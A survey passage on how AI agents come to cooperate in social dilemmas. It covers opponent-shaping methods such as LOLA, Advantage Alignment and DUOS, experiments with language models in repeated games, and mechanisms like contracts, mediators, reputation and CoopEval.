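A LOLA agent also needs to know the other agent's payoffs and policy. Foerster and colleagues showed that it can still learn to cooperate when it estimates the policy from the other agent's actions, but it needs to know the payoffs.

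A different problem arises when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly assumes that the other is a plain learner. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", since each assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA agents may also move away from stable outcomes where plain learners would stay. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent by no longer treating the other agent as a plain learner.

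LOLA's update depends on how parameters represent the policy, even when the behaviour is the same. According to *LOQA* (2024), the successor method in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) avoids this by limiting how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. LOQA, another successor, assumes that the other agent tends to choose actions with high expected returns. It trains the agent to influence those returns instead of simulating the other agent's learning step.

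### The Advantage Alignment formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA's approach to a change in one quantity that many training algorithms already use. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the agent's average expected return in the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t, written A¹ₜ, with

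A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ) · A²ₜ, where the sum covers all earlier times k < t.

- A¹ₜ is agent 1's own advantage, as in ordinary training.
- The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, with more weight on recent events.
- A²ₜ is agent 2's advantage at time t, which is positive if the current actions are good for agent 2.
- β sets the strength of the extra term. In the derivation, it represents how strongly agent 2 favours actions with high expected returns.

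The extra term makes actions that help agent 2 more likely if the interaction has gone well for agent 1, and less likely if it has gone badly. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If agent 1 has had one earlier advantage, +2 in the previous round, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 2.24, so training reinforces cooperation. If that earlier advantage was −2 instead, the modified advantage is −4.24, so training discourages cooperation.

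The past matters because agent 2 chose its earlier actions partly for the returns it expected later. When agent 1 helps agent 2 now, those earlier actions become more valuable to agent 2, which will learn to repeat them. Agent 1 gains from this only if those actions raised its own payoff.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term also consists of products of the two agents' advantages, under a condition on how the policies are parameterised. They also prove that the Advantage Alignment term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push agents away from one. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't move agents that always defect toward cooperation.

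### Reciprocity in language models

Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B on the three games in which ordinary reinforcement learning had made it greedy. The model played half of its games against a current copy of itself and half against earlier versions. The researchers ran the training eight times for each game.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates. Against a program that always defects, they cooperated in the first round and then defected. The table shows average payoffs per round in the two splitting games, with the trained agent's payoff first. The cooperative and greedy partners in Split No-Comm follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative partners are models trained on the sum of both payoffs, and the greedy partners are models trained on their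 own payoff.

| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| copy of itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Two greedy agents get 82.5 each in Split No-Comm and 27.5 each in Trust-and-Split. The trained agents therefore did much better with each other and lost little to greedy partners. An unconditional cooperator loses far more to a greedy partner, getting 68.3 in Split No-Comm.

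The averages for Trust-and-Split include two failed training runs that ended in greedy play. If these runs earned what greedy agents usually earn, the other six averaged about 46 with copies of themselves, close to the maximum of 50. With a cooperative partner, the same adjustment gives about 43 for the agent and 44 for the partner, so the failed runs may explain why the agent appeared to exploit cooperators in this game. In Split No-Comm, where two runs also stayed greedy, the agent still earns about 17 more than a cooperative partner after the adjustment.

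These results change the choice facing two owners who train their agents separately. Training on the sum of both payoffs left them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but choosing between Advantage Alignment and greedy training in Trust-and-Split gives them a stag hunt, based on average payoffs. Advantage Alignment earns 41.6 against a partner that also uses it, compared with 30.0 for greedy training. Against a greedy partner, Advantage Alignment earns 26.2 and greedy training earns 27.5. An owner can therefore expect to earn more by using Advantage Alignment if they think the chance that the other owner will use it is above about 10%.

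Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, using only the new agent's own payoff, and it learned to cooperate. An agent given the same kind of training had learned to mislead and exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

Training with Advantage Alignment requires the other agent's advantages, which depend on its rewards. Piche and colleagues had easy access to these rewards because they controlled both agents. Competing companies would have to share their agents' rewards or estimate each other's. Once trained, an agent needs only its own observations.

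The method can also be unstable. The agents become greedy if β is too small, and if it is too large they can learn to make their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the settings chosen for Qwen failed, and its outputs became malformed. Instructing the untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

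### Cooperation from varied training partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026) got agents to cooperate without a formula for shaping. The agents, developed at Google, learn only from their own payoffs but train against an unusual mix of partners.

The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. An agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent must infer from its partner's moves which kind of partner it has.

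Each agent is a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of the game from round to round. Weis and colleagues trained these agents with a standard algorithm called A2C and with one they call Predictive Policy Improvement, which trains the network to predict how the game will continue. With the second algorithm, the agent uses its predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds for each possible action and favours the action with the better result. Under both algorithms, learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

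Two changes were then tested separately, and the agents learned to defect in both cases. In one version, the agent was told at the start of each game that its partner was another learner or, if the partner's strategy was fixed, exactly what that strategy was. In the other, the fixed strategies were removed.

To explain these results, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Within a game, the agent learned to identify its partner's strategy from the partner's moves and switch to the best response. This is called in-context learning, because the agent's behaviour changes while its parameters stay the same. The best response is sometimes to cooperate. In this game, defecting gains 1 now, and a partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 2. The simplest partners respond only to the agent's last move. Against such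 a partner, a patient agent does better by cooperating if this raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than one half. About one in eight of these partners would meet this condition if their probabilities were random.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent always adapts to get the highest payoff, the new agent learned to extort it, rewarding cooperation just enough to keep the frozen agent cooperating while taking the larger share. The new agent earned about 0.9 per round with Predictive Policy Improvement and 1.25 with A2C.

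Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Fixed extortioners of the kind that Press and Dyson described end up defecting against each other forever. The trained agents, however, could adapt, so each pressured the other into becoming more cooperative during the game, and training reinforced this change. With A2C, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

This explanation fits the two failed versions. Without varied partners, an agent has no reason to learn to adapt. If it knows its partner is another learner, it can use a separate policy for such partners and doesn't need to adapt to them during the game. Either way, the partner can't influence it within the game, and the incentives are the same as in independent learning.

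Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could work for large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied data. Their evidence comes from one two-player game with small networks. They argue that 100 rounds is long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to defect in the last round, and then in earlier ones.

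An experiment by Piche and colleagues suggests that some kinds of variety among training partners are not enough to produce cooperation. When they removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept earlier versions of the model as partners, every run ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of one model are probably much more alike than randomly generated strategies, so this result doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues. It leaves open how varied a language model's partners would need to be.

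### Learning the update rule itself

Researchers worked out the update formulas for LOLA and Advantage Alignment by hand. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, which trains a neural network to produce the updates instead. After each 20-round match, the network takes the agent's own payoff table, both players' moves and the agent's own rewards as input. It then sets how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome.

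Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise the agent's payoff over 100 matches. At first, 40% of training was against copies of the agent, 40% against plain learners and 20% against partners that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. They later added opponents trained to exploit the agent. After training, the network no longer changes and doesn't need the other agent's payoffs, policy or learning rule.

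When DUOS played a plain learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the plain learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To check whether DUOS was influencing how its partner learned, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match. The plain learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore produced the cooperation by changing its own policy over time.

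Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds on average and 99.8% by the end. This result is less surprising given that the training directly rewarded joint success among copies. When copies played each other during training, Lee and colleagues credited both with their average payoff.

The approach also failed to produce shaping in the Coin Game. The simplified update rule used for this game could only scale the ordinary learning step up or down, and training left that step almost unchanged.

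Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them with DUOS. They reproduced LOLA's original results. They failed to reproduce Advantage Alignment's published result for the Prisoner's Dilemma in all six attempts, and with the settings in the LOQA paper, they succeeded with LOQA in only one of three. The code for the original Advantage Alignment experiment wasn't available, so their reconstruction may be at fault. But the six failures, together with the failed runs that Piche and colleagues report, suggest that Advantage Alignment is sensitive to implementation details.

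### Guessing the partner's interests from one's own

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, propose a way for agents to reciprocate when they can't see each other's rewards. An agent first learns Q(own action, partner's action), its estimate of its own future reward in the current state. It also learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then imagines itself in the partner's place by swapping the two actions:

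cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(predicted partner's action, own action).

The second part estimates how well the partner would do if it had the agent's payoffs. The agent learns a cooperative policy from this sum and a hostile one from a similar formula with a minus sign. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 1, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5.

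To decide which policy to use, the agent keeps a running total of how far the value of its partner's actions falls short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. Better-than-expected actions reduce the total, though never below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. The threshold lets the agent tolerate small or occasional shortfalls.

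Without this switch, the cooperative policy is easy to exploit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and a lone defector gets 4, it earned 0.7 per round against a standard reinforcement learner, which earned 3.7. With the switch, the two agents together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both were learning from scratch, while two standard learners together earned 2. The method also achieved the best total in the stag hunt, and in the Traveler's Dilemma it came closer to the best total than two standard learners did.

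It was less successful in CleanUp-Lite, where agents must clean a river so that apples can grow. The agents mainly need to coordinate who cleans and who harvests. The switching agent responded to its partner by repeatedly using a beam to disable it temporarily. The pair's total reward averaged 16, compared with 18 when the agent always used its cooperative policy and 14 for two standard learners, although these figures varied a lot between runs.

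Morri and colleagues' agent uses only its own reward as data, but it tries to increase an estimate of the two agents' total reward, so cooperation is partly built in, unlike in LOLA. The estimate relies on the agents having the same actions and similar interests. The method still worked when their payoffs differed in size but had the same order. But a buyer and a seller want opposite things from a price, so swapping their places could give a misleading estimate.

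### Exploitation, changing partners and larger groups

Opponent shaping can help one agent at another's expense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that Lee and colleagues ran, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round against a plain learner. The learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 it would have got from permanent mutual defection. An owner could therefore lose by letting an agent that adapts in a simple, predictable way keep learning from such a partner.

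One reply is that plain learners can switch to a shaping method. Foerster and colleagues found that an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gains by switching from plain learning to LOLA, and that it can't gain further by using a more sophisticated version of the method to exploit a LOLA agent. According to Weis and colleagues, the ability to extort is even a step towards cooperation, because two agents that can shape each other end up cooperating. The ability to shape helps only if both agents have it, so it doesn't protect an owner who can't retrain their agent or doesn't know that another agent is exploiting it.

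Performance also depends on which other agents are present. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament of Chicken twice, with and without SHAPER, an earlier shaping method that had trained only against plain learners. The table shows the average payoffs of three entrants, with their ranks in brackets. The Reciprocator method rewards an agent for responding in kind to how its partner affects it.

| Method | Without SHAPER | With SHAPER |
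|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 (1st) | 1.52 (3rd) |
| Reciprocator | 1.70 (3rd) | 1.56 (1st) |
| Plain learning | 1.64 (4th) | 1.53 (2nd) |

SHAPER nearly always goes straight. DUOS doesn't give way either, so the two usually crash and DUOS averages only 0.07. The plain learner gives way and gets 0.98 against SHAPER. Adding this one opponent was enough to put plain learning ahead of DUOS. Reciprocator, which came first here, came last in the stag hunt. A single tournament ranking is therefore weak evidence of how a method would do among other agents.

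There is little evidence for larger groups. Weis, Piche, Morri, Lee and their respective colleagues all tested only two players at a time. Morri and colleagues chose this setting partly because, with two players, it is clear who defected and whom to punish. However, Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Commons Harvest, a group game similar to Harvest, and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

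*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for any number of agents. The formula sums the extra term over all the other agents, but multiplies each one's advantage by the same measure of how well the past has gone for the agent itself. If one of ten partners caused a loss, the formula gives the agent a reason to act against all ten. Training over many games might teach the agent to tell its partners apart, but the formula doesn't do this directly.

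## Language-model agents in social dilemmas, with and without enforcement

In the training experiments, agents played their games many times, and the payoffs changed their parameters. Most tests of language models in social dilemmas don't train the model on the game. A researcher describes the game in a prompt, asks the model for a move, adds the result to the prompt and asks again. The payoffs are only numbers in the text, so the model's choices depend on its earlier training, the wording of the prompt and how much it reasons before answering.

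This makes cooperation harder to interpret. A model that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be giving weight to its partner's payoff, repeating advice from its training data, or misreading the payoff table.

### Ten rounds, a hundred rounds and different partners

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 144 two-by-two games, each lasting ten rounds. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, at 85% of the maximum, which is what a player would earn if its partner always made the choices best for that player. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets 0. Steady mutual cooperation therefore scores only 80%, while always exploiting a cooperator scores 100%.

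One partner in this game was a program that defects in the first round and then always cooperates. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. Akata and colleagues describe this as unforgiving, but GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned if it had kept cooperating. When they told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in every round, which earns 95 points. It went back to cooperating when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 didn't change its behaviour in the last round, so the argument that cooperation breaks down when players know which round is last probably doesn't explain its defections.

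GPT-4 did worse in a battle of the sexes, where each player got 10 for meeting at its own favourite event, 7 for meeting at the other player's favourite, and nothing if they went to different events. Its partner alternated between the two events, as people often do, but GPT-4 always chose its own favourite. The two therefore met only half the time, and GPT-4 averaged 5 per round instead of the 8.5 it would have averaged by alternating too. It could predict the partner's moves correctly from the fifth round, but it used this knowledge only when the researchers had it make a prediction before each choice. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later models in this type of game and found near-perfect coordination by the final rounds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moderate coordination for GPT-4o and little for Llama 3.1 405B.

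The researchers also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. In the battle of the sexes, people who faced the version that made predictions before choosing coordinated more often and scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly and scores didn't change noticeably.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) used longer games in *Nicer Than Humans*. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and they repeated each match-up 100 times. Defecting is always the best response to such an opponent, because the model's moves can't affect the opponent's later ones.

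Llama 3 came closest to this, cooperating in less than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, when it almost always did too. Llama 2 mostly defected against opponents that cooperated up to 40% of the time, and became much more cooperative once the opponent's cooperation rate passed 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even against opponents that mostly defected, but never reached full cooperation. Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as a typical human player.

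The amount of history in the prompt also affected whether Llama 2 cooperated. Against an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt contained only the last ten rounds. If the prompt contained the whole game so far, it drifted back toward cooperation and was cooperating fully after the fiftieth round, which a ten-round experiment would not have shown.

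In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to different signals about a partner. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played 20 rounds against scripted partners that used either an extortionate or a generous repeated-game strategy. Before play, the researchers described the partner to the model as cooperative, competitive or unknown. After each round, they showed it a picture of the partner's facial expression.

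Cooperation averaged 74.4% with generous partners and was much lower with extortionate ones. Cooperation was 58.5% with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive. Facial expressions had a smaller effect. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o responded far more consistently to the partner's strategy than people had in an earlier experiment with the same design.

Some models also cooperate where people mostly don't. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared open models with human data. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models exceeded 80%. Researchers can reduce such gaps by adjusting the models' set-up, and *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce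 average human behaviour. This is useful for simulating people, but it is little evidence of how an uncalibrated agent would act for its owner.

### Whether reasoning reduces cooperation

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether this makes models more selfish by comparing four pairs of models in single-round games, with 100 trials each. In the public goods game, each of four players chooses whether to contribute its money to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally. A player gets back only half of its own contribution, but everyone's money doubles if all contribute. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

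| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation falls in every pair, but by widely varying amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched off or on, and its cooperation hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the first place, so its rate had little room to fall. The other differences could partly come from changes in training unrelated to reasoning.

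Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before it chose. With 15 steps, its contribution rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The model had therefore already made self-interest a goal when it wrote those steps, so the selfish choice didn't come simply from thinking longer about the payoffs.

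Their last experiment had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without telling them the number of rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o's contributions then declined. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. An owner choosing between the two models therefore faces a social dilemma much like the choice between training an agent on its own payoff and training it on the sum of all agents' payoffs.

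Later evidence weakens the link between reasoning and defection. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four single-round dilemmas and found that the newer ones almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash defected even when it had to give its decision without explanation. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

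The same model, GPT-4o, had cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues used different payoffs, told every model to maximise its own points, and had GPT-4o reason before answering, and any of these differences could have lowered its cooperation rate. They speculate that newer models defect even when they don't reason before answering because developers now train all models on text from reasoning models.

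Reasoning models cooperate when the game gives them a reason to. In de Melo and colleagues' second study, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 based their choices mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation. Some kept cooperating to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round. These studies suggest that more reasoning and newer training both bring models closer to the best response to the stated payoffs. The best response is to defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be to cooperate in a repeated game.

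### Memorised games and the wording of prompts

Akata and colleagues, like Piche and colleagues, gave the actions neutral labels to keep models from recalling advice about a famous game. Akata's group used F and J, then varied the labels, their order, the cover story and the units of payoff. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all versions except two with payoffs in coins, where mutual cooperation exceeded 10%. Several smaller open models failed at a more basic level, choosing the first option listed more than 95% of the time.

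A model may recognise a game from its payoffs alone, even when the labels are neutral. The models in CoopEval did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or common in training data.

Researchers can also ask the model about the rules. Fontana and colleagues asked about the payoffs, past moves and running totals, and the models usually answered between 80% and 100% of these questions correctly. Llama 2 had often miscounted the totals with an earlier prompt, so the researchers added them to the prompt. Correct answers confirm that a model can read the payoff table, but not that it uses the table when it chooses a move.

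De Melo and colleagues tested this more directly with a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. A player that understands the payoffs should cooperate every time, even with a partner it distrusts. The reasoning models did so almost uniformly, but the older ones did not. Some of the older models' apparent reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore have been a tendency to respond kindly to kind partners, regardless of the payoffs.

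### Contracts and mediators

If agents follow the stated payoffs, the most reliable way to get cooperation is to change those payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player a fine. If both defect, the fines cancel. With a fine of 3, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
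|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better for Row whether Column cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (3 instead of 1). With a fine of f, defecting against a cooperator gives Row 5 − f, which is less than the 3 from cooperating only if f is more than 2. Against a defector, cooperating gives Row f and defecting gives 1, so f must be more than 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant, so neither player has to pay it.

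A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game into Chicken. The fine moves money between the players without changing their total, so it shrinks the opposed part of the game and leaves the shared part unchanged. Fines of 1 and 2 reduce the opposed stakes from 2.5 to 1.5 and 0.5. These are three fifths and one fifth of the original stakes, the same fractions at which the game changed type before.

Contracts leave open how the players divide the gains. If the contract also requires Column to pay Row 1.9 in every case, mutual cooperation pays Row 4.9 and Column 1.1, and Column still does better by signing than by defecting without a contract. No mixture of the original outcomes could give the players these payoffs. Contracts also need a payoff that the players can transfer and someone who can observe the actions and collect the money.

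A mediator can support cooperation without payments. It is a trusted third party that publishes its plan in advance and plays for whoever delegates to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row delegates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
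| Row cooperates | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets at least as much by delegating as by defecting, whatever Column does, and gets 2 more if Column delegates too. Both delegating is therefore an equilibrium. Both defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player gets 1 either way if the other defects.

### Reputation

Reputation extends the logic of repeated games to players who keep changing partners. If future partners can see a player's record and will defect against anyone who has cheated, a cheater loses as much future payoff as under grim trigger.

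Cheating and punishment are hard to tell apart because both appear in the record as defection. A player who punishes a cheat damages its own record unless observers can also see what the cheat did, and judging that may require the records of earlier partners.

Cooperation also requires news of defections to spread far enough. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which players on a social network learn of defections through their neighbours. As conditions gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from all the players to none.

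### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents can also show each other their code, which people can't do. In one of Conitzer and Oesterheld's examples, two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and doesn't care about the other town's streets. If both clean their own streets, each fund gets 30,000. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so the funds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

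Suppose each fund submits a program to make the decision, and each program can read the other before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in a 2004 paper on program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is identical to itself, cooperates if so and defects if not. If both funds submit it, neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other fund's program would then defect. The game is played only once, so cooperation doesn't depend on later punishment.

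A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would stop cooperating if the other program had a single extra space, and different organisations are unlikely to submit identical code. Researchers have proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. A simpler idea is to run the other program and copy its choice, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever.

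Oesterheld's solution is to cooperate with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, an owner who submitted a program that always defects would get 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

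Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this theory concerns the people who choose the programs. It doesn't explain how a learning agent would discover such a program by itself.

### CoopEval's four games and the mechanisms it compares

CoopEval compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts using the same language models. Tewolde and colleagues chose four dilemmas.

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.
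- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise the lower-priced seller gets its price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. The only equilibrium is for both to choose $2.
- In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest another $4 with the second, who already holds $1 of the first player's money. The second player's business multiplies the investment by four. Without knowing the first player's choice, the second player decides whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them. If the first player invests and the second shares, both get 10, but in equilibrium both get 4.
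- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute $1. The pool grows by half and is divided equally, so a player gets back 50 cents of each dollar it contributes.

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The repetition mechanism gave each agent a record of its last three rounds with the same partner. The reputation mechanism changed partners every round and gave each agent its partner's recent history, either alone or with the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Under both mechanisms, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8.

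For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator's plan or a set of payments. The agents then voted by approving any proposals they liked. Finally, each agent decided whether to use the winning mediator or accept the winning contract, and played the game. The researchers tested every combination of models three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support mutual cooperation as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in these games, though reputation does so only with the fuller history. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the experiments test whether the models reach the better equilibrium.

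The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulated selection process that starts with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increases the share of the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average with equal numbers | Highest and lowest model | Average after selection |
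|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.07 | GPT-5.2 0.14, GPT-4o −0.13 | 0.02 |
| repetition | 0.59 | Gemini without reasoning 0.65, GPT-4o 0.50 | 0.99 |
| reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | Qwen 0.40, Gemini without reasoning 0.20 | not calculated |
| reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Qwen 0.32, Gemini without reasoning 0.09 | not calculated |
| mediation | 0.70 | Gemini with reasoning 0.87, GPT-4o 0.24 | 1.00 |
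| contracts | 0.80 | Gemini without reasoning 1.14, GPT-4o 0.45 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed the most cooperative agents and lowered the average. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the agents that did badly under those mechanisms, and the rest cooperated almost completely. Selection was only among these six models, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an owner trained an agent specifically to exploit a mechanism.

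### Why contracts worked and reputation did not

One good proposal was enough for a contract to succeed, because all the agents voted on the same list of proposals. The proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting, in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder because the second player gains 10 by keeping the proceeds of a full investment, and a smaller payment doesn't remove that temptation. For most models, only 50% to 67% of proposed contracts made cooperation an equilibrium in the trust game, compared with 83% for Claude.

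Once a contract was in force, choosing an action required little reasoning. Mistakes were easier to make with the mediator, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to it. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts also produced the most unequal payoffs. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if every agent had cooperated, so it must have gained at other agents' expense. Claude averaged only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that mostly disappeared once GPT-4o and Qwen became rare.

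Reputation failed for several reasons. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before any model had a record. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, so records quickly filled with defections.

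The models cooperated less when they were shown more past rounds or the histories of earlier partners. Cooperation increased when future rounds became less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. Uncertainty about other players appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions under the reputation mechanism, far more than under the other mechanisms.

These results seem to conflict with de Melo and colleagues' finding that a good reputation increases cooperation, but the setups differed. De Melo and colleagues summarised the partner's reputation in words and kept the same partner for 20 rounds, whereas the agents in CoopEval had to interpret raw records of players they might not meet again. Giving agents a reliable summary might work better, though someone would have to decide which defections count as justified. Gao and Raffo's open models cooperated with changing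 partners without such a summary, but agents that do this are easy to exploit.

Mechanisms that reward cooperation don't always help agents coordinate. Tewolde and colleagues also tested agents on the stag hunt, in which both players already prefer the same equilibrium. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the stag. Every mechanism except contracts solved this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because the extra rules in contracts confused these less capable models.

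### Earlier contracts between trained agents

Researchers had already tried contracts with reinforcement learners. Tewolde and colleagues cite work by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in which some forms of contract rule out equilibria with a low total payoff but can leave the gains divided very unequally. This can happen when one agent makes an offer that the other can only accept or refuse, such as the contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma that gives the two agents 4.9 and 1.1. Voting on several proposals, as in CoopEval, gives agents a better chance of avoiding such terms but doesn't guarantee a fair division.

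The agents that negotiated contracts in Diplomacy chose from moves that a program had sampled for them. The language models in CoopEval wrote their own terms from a description of the game, so the same agents could use contracts in four dilemmas. CoopEval's agents could refuse a contract but couldn't break one they had accepted, so it didn't test whether they would break contracts, as some agents did in Diplomacy.

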